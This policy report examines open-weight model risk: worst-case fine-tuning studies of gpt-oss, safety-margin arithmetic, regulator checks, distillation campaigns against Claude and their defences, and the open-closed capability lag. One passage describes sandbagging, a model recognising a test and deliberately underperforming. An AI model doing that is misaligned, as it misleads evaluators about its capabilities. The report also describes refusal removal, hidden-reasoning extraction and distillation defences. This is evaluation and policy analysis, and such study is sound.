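These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and, as they point out, researchers may choose tests that favor their technique. The figures also describe models that had not yet been trained to reason at length or use tools. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to do both before release, so outsiders can't gain those improvements again.

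### The worst-case study of gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured how much more capable further training could make a model. They assumed an attacker who had technical experts and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then used OpenAI's best internal methods to train one version to do as well as possible in biology and another in hacking.

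The team wanted to know whether either version would reach "High", a danger level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They mainly compared the versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. To see what a release would add, they also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

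The biology version improved on many tests. On long questions about creating biological threats, the ordinary model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the biology version beat the expert baseline of roughly 20%. It scored one point above o3 on a test of practical know-how, but below o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It generally matched or slightly beat the open-weight models, with a clear lead on one test. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the biology version averaged about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model and roughly matched o3.

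The hacking version's gain on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. None of the models could break into any of five simulated computer networks without help. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding web access. The original model never refused the hacking tests, and web searches helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It usually failed for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

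More attempts would have raised the model's success rate, but slowly. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75% of them. If every exercise were equally hard, far fewer attempts would be enough, so the model must almost never solve some of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws on a private machine could make hundreds of attempts, but making that many against a live system would risk detection.

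The study also tested a mild form of data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in the model's training, but had not done so for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After the team removed o4-mini's refusals in the same way, the two models had similar biology scores, so the halving had no visible effect. This is consistent with the *Deep Ignorance* results, because O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly all the relevant text they could find, and a model can still learn most of what is in a large collection from half of it.

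Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open-weight models without advancing them significantly. They did not fine-tune the rival models, so they probably underestimated those models' capabilities and overestimated what gpt-oss would add, which errs on the side of caution for a release decision. But they also warn that releases that each add a little can together reach a dangerous level, and DeepSeek's policy has the same weakness.

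### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. OpenAI reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as urgent. For example, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting based on procedures that scientists had used themselves and that were not online. It declined to apply a more elaborate scaffold to every test because it expected little further gain.

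According to METR (2025), OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but it did remove a reference to differences between a confidential draft of the study and the final version. OpenAI did not ask METR to judge whether it should release the model.

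METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for a High rating. The earlier o3 model had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. A model's rating could therefore depend heavily on ProtocolQA, and an early version of that test had overestimated performance until OpenAI corrected it and reran the models. When METR asked what results would make a model High, OpenAI described a "holistic process" and said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders could see how gpt-oss compared with o3 and with experts, but not how close either model had come to the High threshold.

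Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports that the company later ran this kind of worst-case fine-tuning study on its open-weight Inkling models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, and one of them, FAR.AI, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

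Other developers have published much less. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Moonshot's scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro don't show how capable the restricted version could become if someone else trained it further.

### Working out a safety margin

A developer can set out its decision as a sum. It has reason to publish the weights only if

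tested level + expected later gains + measurement error < threshold.

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose a model scores 40% on a hacking test as released and 52% after the developer's best attempt to raise it. The developer considers 70% dangerous, and it has found that each doubling of training compute adds about 3 points. It can then convert a compute-equivalent gain into points:

later gains = 3 × log₂(CEG).

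A gain of 5 is worth about 7 points and a gain of 20 about 13. For measurement error, the developer can use the usual 95% margin for a score p on n questions:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

At 52%, this is about 5 points with 400 questions and 10 with 100.

| Assumptions | Tested level | Later gains | Measurement error | Total | Compared with 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 5, 400 questions | 52 | 7 | 5 | 64 | 6 below |
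| Gain of 20, 400 questions | 52 | 13 | 5 | 70 | No margin |
| Gain of 20, 100 questions | 52 | 13 | 10 | 75 | 5 above |
| Gain of 20, 400 questions, tested only as released | 40 | 13 | 5 | 58 | 12 below |

The last row looks safest only because the developer never tried to raise the model's capabilities. The first two rows lead to different decisions, although both gains are within the range that Davidson and colleagues found. The estimate of later gains therefore matters at least as much as the test itself, even though it is the number with the least evidence behind it.

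Techniques discovered after release make the estimate harder. If outsiders found techniques worth another factor of 5 every year, the total in the first row would be 64 after one year and 71 after two. A developer can't restrict weights it has already published, so Tse and colleagues recommend that it take extra precautions at a lower capability level.

The threshold can also change. Thinking Machines Lab argues that a model too risky to publish today may become less risky as defenders fix their systems. In the example, better defences might raise the score at which a model becomes dangerous from 70% to 75%. A developer relying on this would be betting that defences improve faster than techniques for raising the model's score.

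A developer can also build the margin into the test by setting a low pass mark. Davidson and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which in 2023 counted a task as passed if its model succeeded 10% of the time, and considered a danger threshold met if the model passed half the tasks. This method doesn't require a forecast in points, but someone still has to decide how low to set the pass mark.

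### Why the tested level may be too low

Adding questions reduces the measurement error in this sum but doesn't help if the test failed to draw out the model's full ability. OpenAI says its hacking scores probably understate what the model can do, because better scaffolds or training could raise them substantially. The failures that Wallace and colleagues describe give some reason to expect such gains, since software that tracks time limits or makes the model return to an abandoned approach might fix several of them without teaching the model anything new about hacking. Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds, and their hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software.

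A model can also score below its ability because it refuses to answer, or because it sandbags, meaning that it recognises a test and gives worse answers than it could. METR asked OpenAI to report refusals separately from failures of ability. Sandbagging is harder to deal with, but fine-tuning on good answers usually brought out the hidden ability of the password-locked models, so a worst-case fine-tuning study also partly checks for it. The check is less reliable on tasks for which the developer has few good answers to train on, which may include the most dangerous tasks.

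Someone might also raise a model in a way the developer never considered. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains a model for its own work and then publishes the result. The start-up might have more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined and no intention of causing harm, but anyone could download its improved model. OpenAI's study did not cover this case. OpenAI also did not test putting back the biology text it had filtered out. Wallace and colleagues thought this was unlikely to bring quick gains, but listed it among the things that might have raised the model further.

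### Keeping up with larger budgets

The assumed budget was large compared with the cost of the model. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b for 2.1 million GPU-hours, which would cost $6.3 million at the $3 an hour used earlier. An attacker with $1 million could pay for about a sixth of that, and one with $7 million for all of it. At the upper end, a lack of expertise would be a bigger obstacle to building a model from scratch than a lack of computing power.

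A test's budget also goes out of date as computing gets cheaper. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years. To find out what an attacker with $1 million could do four years after release, a developer would have to spend $4 million on the test now. That is less than 1% of the training cost for a model that cost $500 million to train. A small company that trained its model for $5 million would find the expense much harder to justify.

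Larger models give some protection, at least for a while. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and skill, which limits how many people can misuse them. By contrast, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU.

Time and expert help may be harder for a developer to get than computing power. OpenAI's reviewers could request only changes that took less than three weeks, while outsiders can work on the published weights for years. A developer can at least show how the score changed as it spent more. If the score levelled off long before the money ran out, spending more on the same method would probably add little. If the score was still rising at the end, the developer has not found the limit.

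### What a regulator could check

A regulator with a copy of the weights could repeat many of these tests. It could measure the model as released, at every reasoning setting and with tools, and separate refusals from wrong answers. It could download rival open-weight models and check the claim that a release adds little to what they can already do. It could also commission secret test questions, so that no developer could train a model to do well on them.

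The regulator could fine-tune the model too. Raising it above the threshold would disprove the safety claim, but a failed attempt would be weaker evidence for the claim, because the regulator's staff might have less computing power or skill than a determined attacker. OpenAI used its own training software for the gpt-oss study and published only an outline of the method, so a regulator would struggle to match the study without the company's help.

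A regulator cannot check some claims from the weights alone. To confirm what a developer filtered out, it would need to inspect the training data. It would also need the developer's danger thresholds, preferably fixed before anyone saw the results. METR suggests that developers publish these thresholds, or at least share each update with outside reviewers in advance. Özcan and colleagues warn that without common rules, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

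A regulator could do most of this work after publication, when it would no longer need permission to obtain the weights, but a bad result could then serve only as a warning about the next model. To affect the decision to release a model, the regulator would need the weights some weeks or months before the public gets them.

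## Can outsiders rebuild a withheld capability from a model's outputs?

Outsiders can rebuild part of a withheld capability by training an open-weight model on a closed model's answers. This can transfer skills such as mathematics and coding for much less than they cost to develop. Outsiders still need a good model to start from, and copying alone is unlikely to take them past the model they copy. American companies and officials say several Chinese developers have done this on a very large scale. Anthropic has published counts of accounts and messages to support the claim, but outsiders can't check them, and they don't show how much the copying improved any model.

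### What a student can learn from a teacher

In distillation, the stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. The simplest version is ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text. For each word that the teacher wrote, the training software minimises

loss = −log p_student(teacher's word),

where p_student is the probability that the student gives to that word after everything that came before it. The loss is low when the student would have written the same thing.

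The text shows which word the teacher chose, but not which others it nearly chose. If the student's developer also has the teacher's probabilities, the software can minimise

loss = −Σ p_teacher(v) × log p_student(v),

where the sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary. Suppose the teacher would end a sentence with "locked" 60% of the time, "damaged" 30% and "missing" 10%. One copy of the text contains just one of these words. To estimate the 30% to within about a percentage point, someone would need some 2,100 answers to the same prompt, because √(0.3 × 0.7 / 2,100) = 0.01. Companies that sell access to closed models usually return only text, or the probabilities of a few likely words. Full probabilities are therefore mostly available to developers distilling their own models, for example to make unlearning last.

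The other rich source is the working that many models write out before they answer. An answer in the AIME mathematics competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it carries at most log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. If the working is 5,000 tokens long and each token holds only half a bit that the student couldn't have predicted, the working carries 2,500 bits. The student trains with the same loss as on any other text, but it learns a series of small steps and doesn't have to guess how the teacher got from the question to the answer.

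Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful one. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. This was legitimate, as is much other distillation. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI offers distillation tools to business customers, and that the Allen Institute for AI used distillation for its open model Olmo 3.

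### How a closed model can lift an open one

Suppose a developer publishes a model that scores 45% on a programming test and keeps one that scores 80% behind a paid service. Customers train the published model on the private one's answers and raise it to 66%. The recovery fraction is

R = (66 − 45) / (80 − 45) = 0.6,

although they never had the private weights. In terms of the data-processing inequality, the answers are the outside information, W. They could just as well come from another company's model.

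Limits on the teacher's service partly carry over to the student. When Anthropic's software sends a request for malware to Opus 4.8 instead of Fable, anyone collecting answers gets Opus 4.8's. But ordinary programming requests still go to the stronger model, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that building exploits is just coding aimed at someone else's systems. A student could therefore learn much of a restricted skill from answers that there was no reason to block.

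The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models while developing GLM-5.3. A US centre for AI standards rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but that rating is not evidence of where Zhipu got the ability. Zhipu did not immediately reply to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

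### The accounts that Anthropic traced

The most detailed public accusation is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). The company said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests were after |
|---|---|---|
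| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms that saw the same behaviour. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details are specific enough to be persuasive, but Anthropic only described the records and did not publish them.

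The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what the developers gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to train its own small model. MiniMax's 13 million are 16 times as many as those examples, but one coding task can take dozens of exchanges. At 50 per task, 13 million would cover 260,000 tasks. Some of DeepSeek's requests also had Claude grade answers. With this method, the student model writes its own answers, and the teacher model's grades serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

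Later accusations involved many more messages. Hindustan Times says Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. ChinaTalk attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, in a campaign aimed at software engineering and long tasks. One distillation case involved Fable or Mythos-class models, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

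### Replies and doubts

None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February post. Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The Chinese government has called the American companies' claims groundless.

Nathan Lambert, a writer who advocates for open models, made the sharpest criticism in July. In *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) wrote that Anthropic had shared "minimal technical evidence" alongside strongly worded policy recommendations. He called the campaign regulatory capture because Anthropic would gain a great deal if Washington banned the Chinese models it has made accusations about. He also argued that if Anthropic's technology is as powerful as it claims, the company should be able to secure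 its own service. If its models are truly dangerous, he thinks it shouldn't let people query them directly through a service.

Lambert's point about motive is fair, but an accusation can serve a company's commercial interests and still be true. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar campaigns, according to Chan, who testified to a House committee in April. Both are Anthropic's rivals but share its interest in weaker Chinese competition, so their support is only partly independent. In another post on his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert accepted that distillation can help a developer catch up much more quickly, but judged the likely impact of the reported exchanges "very mixed". He thought most distillation was fairly mundane, using a model to clean up and refine existing data.

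### Was Kimi K3 built on Fable?

Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He said the company had built an internal platform that switched between several ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that he also accused Moonshot of acquiring restricted Nvidia chips.

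The timing makes it harder to believe that Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from Fable. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) reports doubts that anyone could distil a model on that scale in 15 days, counting from Fable's release on 1 July. Anthropic first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, which allows 37 days, though 19 days of American export controls probably took up about half of them. Moonshot could hardly have trained a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch in either period. If it used Fable's answers, it presumably did so in the last stages of training, on a model that was already strong.

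The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers and found that it called itself Claude in a significant share of them. This suggests that K3's training data included text written by Claude, but such text is also common on the internet, and the name doesn't show which Claude model wrote it. Researchers told the South China Morning Post that the distillation claims lacked evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). Moonshot had not commented when ASCII.jp published its article.

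Access to the weights may not settle such disputes. According to Weijin Research, one paper looked for signs of distillation in several widely used open models and found them in two, but cautioned that the existence of distillation "cannot be causally proven" from a model's behaviour. The best evidence would be Moonshot's training records or the intelligence behind Kratsios's statement.

### How much of the lead distillation might explain

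According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes about 6.5 months of the lead that the top American labs should have from their advantage in computing. The institute puts that lead at about 13 months, based on a roughly 16-fold computing advantage and how capabilities have grown with computing in the past.

This can be expressed as a compute-equivalent gain. If every doubling of computing adds the same number of months, then half the lead corresponds to

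16^(6.5/13) = 4.

So distillation would help a Chinese developer about as much as having four times the computing power.

The 6.5-month estimate is the weaker of the two figures, because the institute had little to base it on beyond results such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments. DeepSeek was copying its own model and could see everything that model wrote. A company copying Claude through fraudulent accounts sees less of what the model writes and may lose access partway through. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that the gap, which researchers put at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. The gain from distillation would then be a little under three to six months, so the institute's estimate is slightly above his range.

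Distillation is also hard to separate from the other advantages of coming second. A developer a few months behind can read about techniques that already work, or buy training data and practice environments after the price has dropped. ChinaTalk therefore estimates that the total benefit of following is somewhat above 6.5 months. Chan told the House committee that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress.

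### Shutting out accounts and hiding the reasoning

A company that sells access to a model can't hide the model's outputs from its customers, so its first defence is to control who can become one. Anthropic verifies some types of account and looks for many similar requests from accounts that seem coordinated. Resellers make this difficult. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed distillation requests with ordinary ones, and replaced any account that Anthropic banned.

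The second defence is to hide the reasoning or show customers only a summary written by a cheaper model. The hidden reasoning of Claude models is about five times as long as the displayed summary, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). After researchers found a weakness in this defence in August, Anthropic and OpenAI tightened it. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning then fell from 54% to under 1%.

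Anthropic said on 12 October that, with its new measures in place, distillers were extracting 90% to 99% fewer reasoning tokens. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* lists the main changes: Anthropic restricted the movement of reasoning between accounts and models, trained two classifiers to recognise attempts to extract it, and sped up its bans, some of which came less than two hours after a campaign began. Since 24 September it has also charged for some blocked requests, so that repeated attempts cost money.

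Defenses against copying also affect honest customers. In a long conversation, a developer's software sends Claude's earlier reasoning back in encrypted form so that the model can continue from it. On the newest models, Anthropic accepts that reasoning only from the account that created it or a linked one. Otherwise Anthropic's software drops the reasoning, and the next answer may be slower and use more tokens. Some developers had to rewrite their programs, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Anthropic says its classifiers block harmless requests at a rate below 0.1%. A customer sending a million requests could still have hundreds blocked, and might be charged for them. Anthropic also loses money when it stops people from copying its models, because they were paying for access. Hindustan Times puts the possible loss at 5% to 7% of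 Anthropic's revenue.

Anthropic measured the reduction itself, on its own service, and nobody has audited the figure, which covers only reasoning tokens. If messages fell by the same 99%, the 180 million collected over five months would become 1.8 million, still more than twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards, but there is some outside evidence that they work for now. Tom's Hardware cites a report in The Information that hidden reasoning has become a problem for DeepSeek.

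Toner (2026) warned the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that some measures against distillation could backfire, for example by making American companies less competitive. She recommended measures such as sharing intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse, which also help against theft and other threats.

### Rebuilding the missing steps

Hiding the reasoning protects a model only if outsiders can't produce a good substitute. Zhang (2026) tested this in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, using models trained to write plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and, optionally, a short summary. The reconstructions overlapped heavily with the real reasoning where it was available. Student models trained on the reconstructions did better in mathematics, science and coding than those trained on other models' answers and summaries.

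*RECAST* (2026) goes further by reconstructing reasoning from only the final answer. In one request, the closed model under study used 9,949 tokens and returned only its answer. The researchers intend the reconstruction to be reasoning that people can check and use for training, and they don't claim that it matches what the model actually wrote.

By the data-processing inequality, a reconstruction can't contain more information about the hidden reasoning than the answer, the summary and the reconstructing model's own knowledge provide. The model must therefore invent much of the reconstruction itself, with the answer in view. An invented proof, unlike the detail a neural network invents for a satellite image, can be as useful as the original if every step is valid. The danger is an invalid argument that happens to reach the right answer, because a model trained on it would learn to reason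 badly.

For some tasks, outsiders hardly need the model's reasoning. When Claude works on a programming task, its commands to edit files and run tests usually go to the customer's own computer, where the customer can see them. ChinaTalk points out that a developer can train on these actions and the finished code, check the code by running it, and add its own reinforcement learning. Hiding the reasoning gives more protection when the visible answer is a single number.

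### Answers that teach badly

A third defence leaves the answers visible but makes them poor training material. Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed doing this while the teacher writes. Their software uses a stand-in student to estimate how much each possible next word would harm a model trained on it, then makes the harmful words more likely. In simplified form,

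new weight of a word = p_teacher(word) × e^(λ × estimated harm),

and the software rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The number λ sets the strength of the defence, and at zero the teacher writes normally. Suppose the teacher gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the second has an estimated harm of 5, the first has none, and λ is 0.1. The second word's weight becomes 0.4 × e^0.5, or about 0.66, so its probability rises from 40% to 52%.

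The teacher now sometimes outputs a word it would otherwise have ranked second, and every customer receives the result. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that on school mathematics problems, a student's accuracy fell by about 40% when the teacher's fell by 20%. If those are relative figures, a teacher that used to solve 90 out of 100 problems would now solve 72. Honest customers would see nearly three times as many mistakes, which few companies could ask them to accept. The method still performed much better than making the teacher's word choices more random.

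The damage may not last either. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) retested the method with Alibaba's small Qwen models, using a teacher of 1.5 billion parameters and a student of 0.5 billion. The researchers trained the student on reasoning altered at three strengths, and the defence broke down after the student was given reinforcement learning. This makes sense for mathematics, where software can check each answer and reward the student for the right ones, regardless of what it learned from the teacher. The damage would presumably be harder to repair in subjects without such a check.

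### What the student still has to do for itself

Distillation works best for skills that a few hundred thousand examples can mostly show, such as solving mathematics problems or coding tasks. It is much less suited to broad knowledge, because showing that would take millions of answers to questions nobody has thought to ask. The student model also needs enough knowledge to learn from the outputs it copies. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* describes distillation as shortening the costly last stretch between a strong base model and one near the frontier. The developer still has to pay for the base model.

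That last stretch takes up a growing share of the total computing. American companies now use more than half their computing for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. Reinforcement learning is slow because a model has to find solutions by trial and error, while a student model can start with solutions its teacher has already found. A follower can therefore save more by copying the results as the leaders put more computing into reinforcement learning.

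Distillation is a poor way to surpass the model being copied, though. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. He thinks distilling Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to get ahead, according to a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. The Information reported that the ban was also meant to avoid angering the White House. A developer can use reinforcement learning to push a distilled model past the original, but it then needs the computing power that distillation had allowed it to do without.

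## How long does a ceiling matter when rivals release stronger models?

A ceiling on one open-weight model keeps an ability from the public only until someone else publishes a model that has it. In late 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by roughly three to seven months, depending on the test. One developer's ceiling usually adds a shorter delay than that, and it adds none if a stronger open-weight model is already out.

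### Measuring the open-closed lag

The open-closed lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open-weight model matching it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the time from the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well as the open model to the day the open model's weights became public. He uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

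Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No other open-weight model had matched that score by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, led the American open-weight models with 323, a level that Fable 5 had reached 177 days before 3 December.

The lag grows daily until the next strong open-weight model appears, then drops, so an average is more informative than the lag on a single date. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

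The choice of test matters at least as much as the date. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, shows this well because several groups measured it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure built from hard benchmarks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own general and cyber tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

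| Test of GLM-5.2 | Tester | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| General ability | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Cyber ability | CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks | AISI | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks | AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI's short test has 70 tasks, such as reverse engineering a program, with five attempts at each. In the long test, a model must break into a simulated company network through a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the long test as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than the short test has tasks, and because a model can stall through poor planning as well as a lack of hacking skill. AISI puts the overall cyber lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through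 most of 2025. The true lag may be slightly shorter, since AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models.

Later models did not clearly continue that trend. In October, Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2's successor, 6 to 7 months behind on its cyber index. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at release on Raschka's general measure, but The Decoder reported that CAISI and AISI jointly found it far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks.

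Older comparisons differ even more. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open-weight model of July 2024, 71 days behind the closed model it matched. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, finds that a Llama model of that size took more than a year to match GPT-4. The two comparisons use different closed models, so they count from different starting dates.

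A small error in a score can have the same effect. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. Of those two, only Gemini 3 Pro reached Kimi's score, so the lag is five months. If Kimi had scored two points lower, the lag would be measured from GPT-5 instead and would be more than eight months. That lower score is within Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi, which runs from 148.4 to 159.3.

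Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) avoids some of this jumpiness by fitting a trend to METR's data on how long a task models can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It finds a lag of about 4.4 months. The task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months on this fit, so the closed models' tasks are longer by a factor of

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74.

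When the best closed model can manage 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight model can manage about 7-hour ones. Mozilla also finds that task length doubles faster for open-weight models than for closed ones, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, but Mozilla calls its calculation simplified, and a small change in either doubling time would change that estimate a lot.

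All these figures measure how long ago a closed model reached the level of today's open-weight models, which may differ from how long today's best closed models will stay ahead. AISI warns that its result does not predict when open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Raschka counts only models that the public could use, so he leaves out Mythos Preview and anything the companies were still testing in private.

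### The delay from a single ceiling

The delay that one developer's ceiling causes is

delay = date another open-weight model reaches the level − date the uncapped model would have come out,

or zero if the other model came first. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro private, the public would have gone without an open-weight model at 337 for at least 29 days, since no other had reached that score by 3 December. If Amazon had kept Ergo private, the delay would have been zero, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already 14 points ahead. So a ceiling matters most on the leading open-weight model, and how long it matters depends on the model in second place. The lag behind closed models only comes into it if every open developer holds back at once.

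Whether a ceiling on one domain still matters has to be judged by rival models' scores in that domain. Moonshot's restrictions on K3.1 Pro lose their purpose when another open-weight model is as good at hacking as the unrestricted version, even if that model is worse at everything else.

Some ceilings are meant to be temporary. In August, Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of its hacking ability, and used the time to test the model and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

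When an open-weight model catches up, it is often much cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but someone could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

### Letting the strongest rival set the limit

Suppose that on 13 July 2026 the White House had turned the idea it was then discussing into a firm ceiling, barring American open-weight releases stronger than the best Chinese one. The leading open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, scored 51 on the Intelligence Index. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that three days later Moonshot presented Kimi K3, which scored 57, three points below the best closed American model. Once Moonshot published the weights, the American ceiling would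 have risen by six points without anyone in Washington having considered whether a model scoring 57 was safe.

By Raschka's scores, Amazon would have had to hold Ergo back if Kimi K3 had been the reference. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights at the end of July. With a lag of 95 days, K3 matched a closed model from around late April. Fable 5, the first closed model to reach Ergo's score of 323, came out only in June, so K3 must have scored below 323. Moonshot then published K3.1 Pro on 4 November, which raised the ceiling to 337, and Amazon could have released Ergo on 1 December, 14 points below the ceiling.

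At that point Ergo would have added little marginal risk. The trouble comes from adding up many such decisions. Let H(x) be the harm to expect when the strongest open-weight model is at level x. A release that raises the level from x₀ to x₁ adds H(x₁) − H(x₀), the next adds H(x₂) − H(x₁), and so on. The levels in between cancel, so the total after n releases is

H(xₙ) − H(x₀).

Suppose, with invented figures, that expected harm is $10 million a year at a capability level of 50 and $1 billion a year at 80. If developers go from 50 to 80 in 30 releases, each release adds $33 million a year on average. A reviewer who compares each model only with the one before it may approve all 30, although together they add $990 million a year.

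If two countries used each other's best open-weight model as a strict limit, neither could release a stronger one, and the limit would never rise. Real rules are rarely that strict. Scores are uncertain, so an official might accept a model that scores up to three points above the rival's best. If both countries started at 50, an American developer could publish a model at 53, a Chinese developer could follow at 56, and the American developer could then publish at 59. After ten releases the best open model would score 80, though each developer could truthfully say its model was about as strong as one already available.

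DeepSeek's policy has a looser version of the same allowance, since the company can still approve the release of a model that beats the strongest open-weight one. If the US government tied its ceiling to Chinese models, a stronger DeepSeek release would raise the American limit. Any American model that then took the lead would raise the level DeepSeek uses to judge its next release. Officials could limit how far the ceilings rise by also comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date, such as a year earlier.

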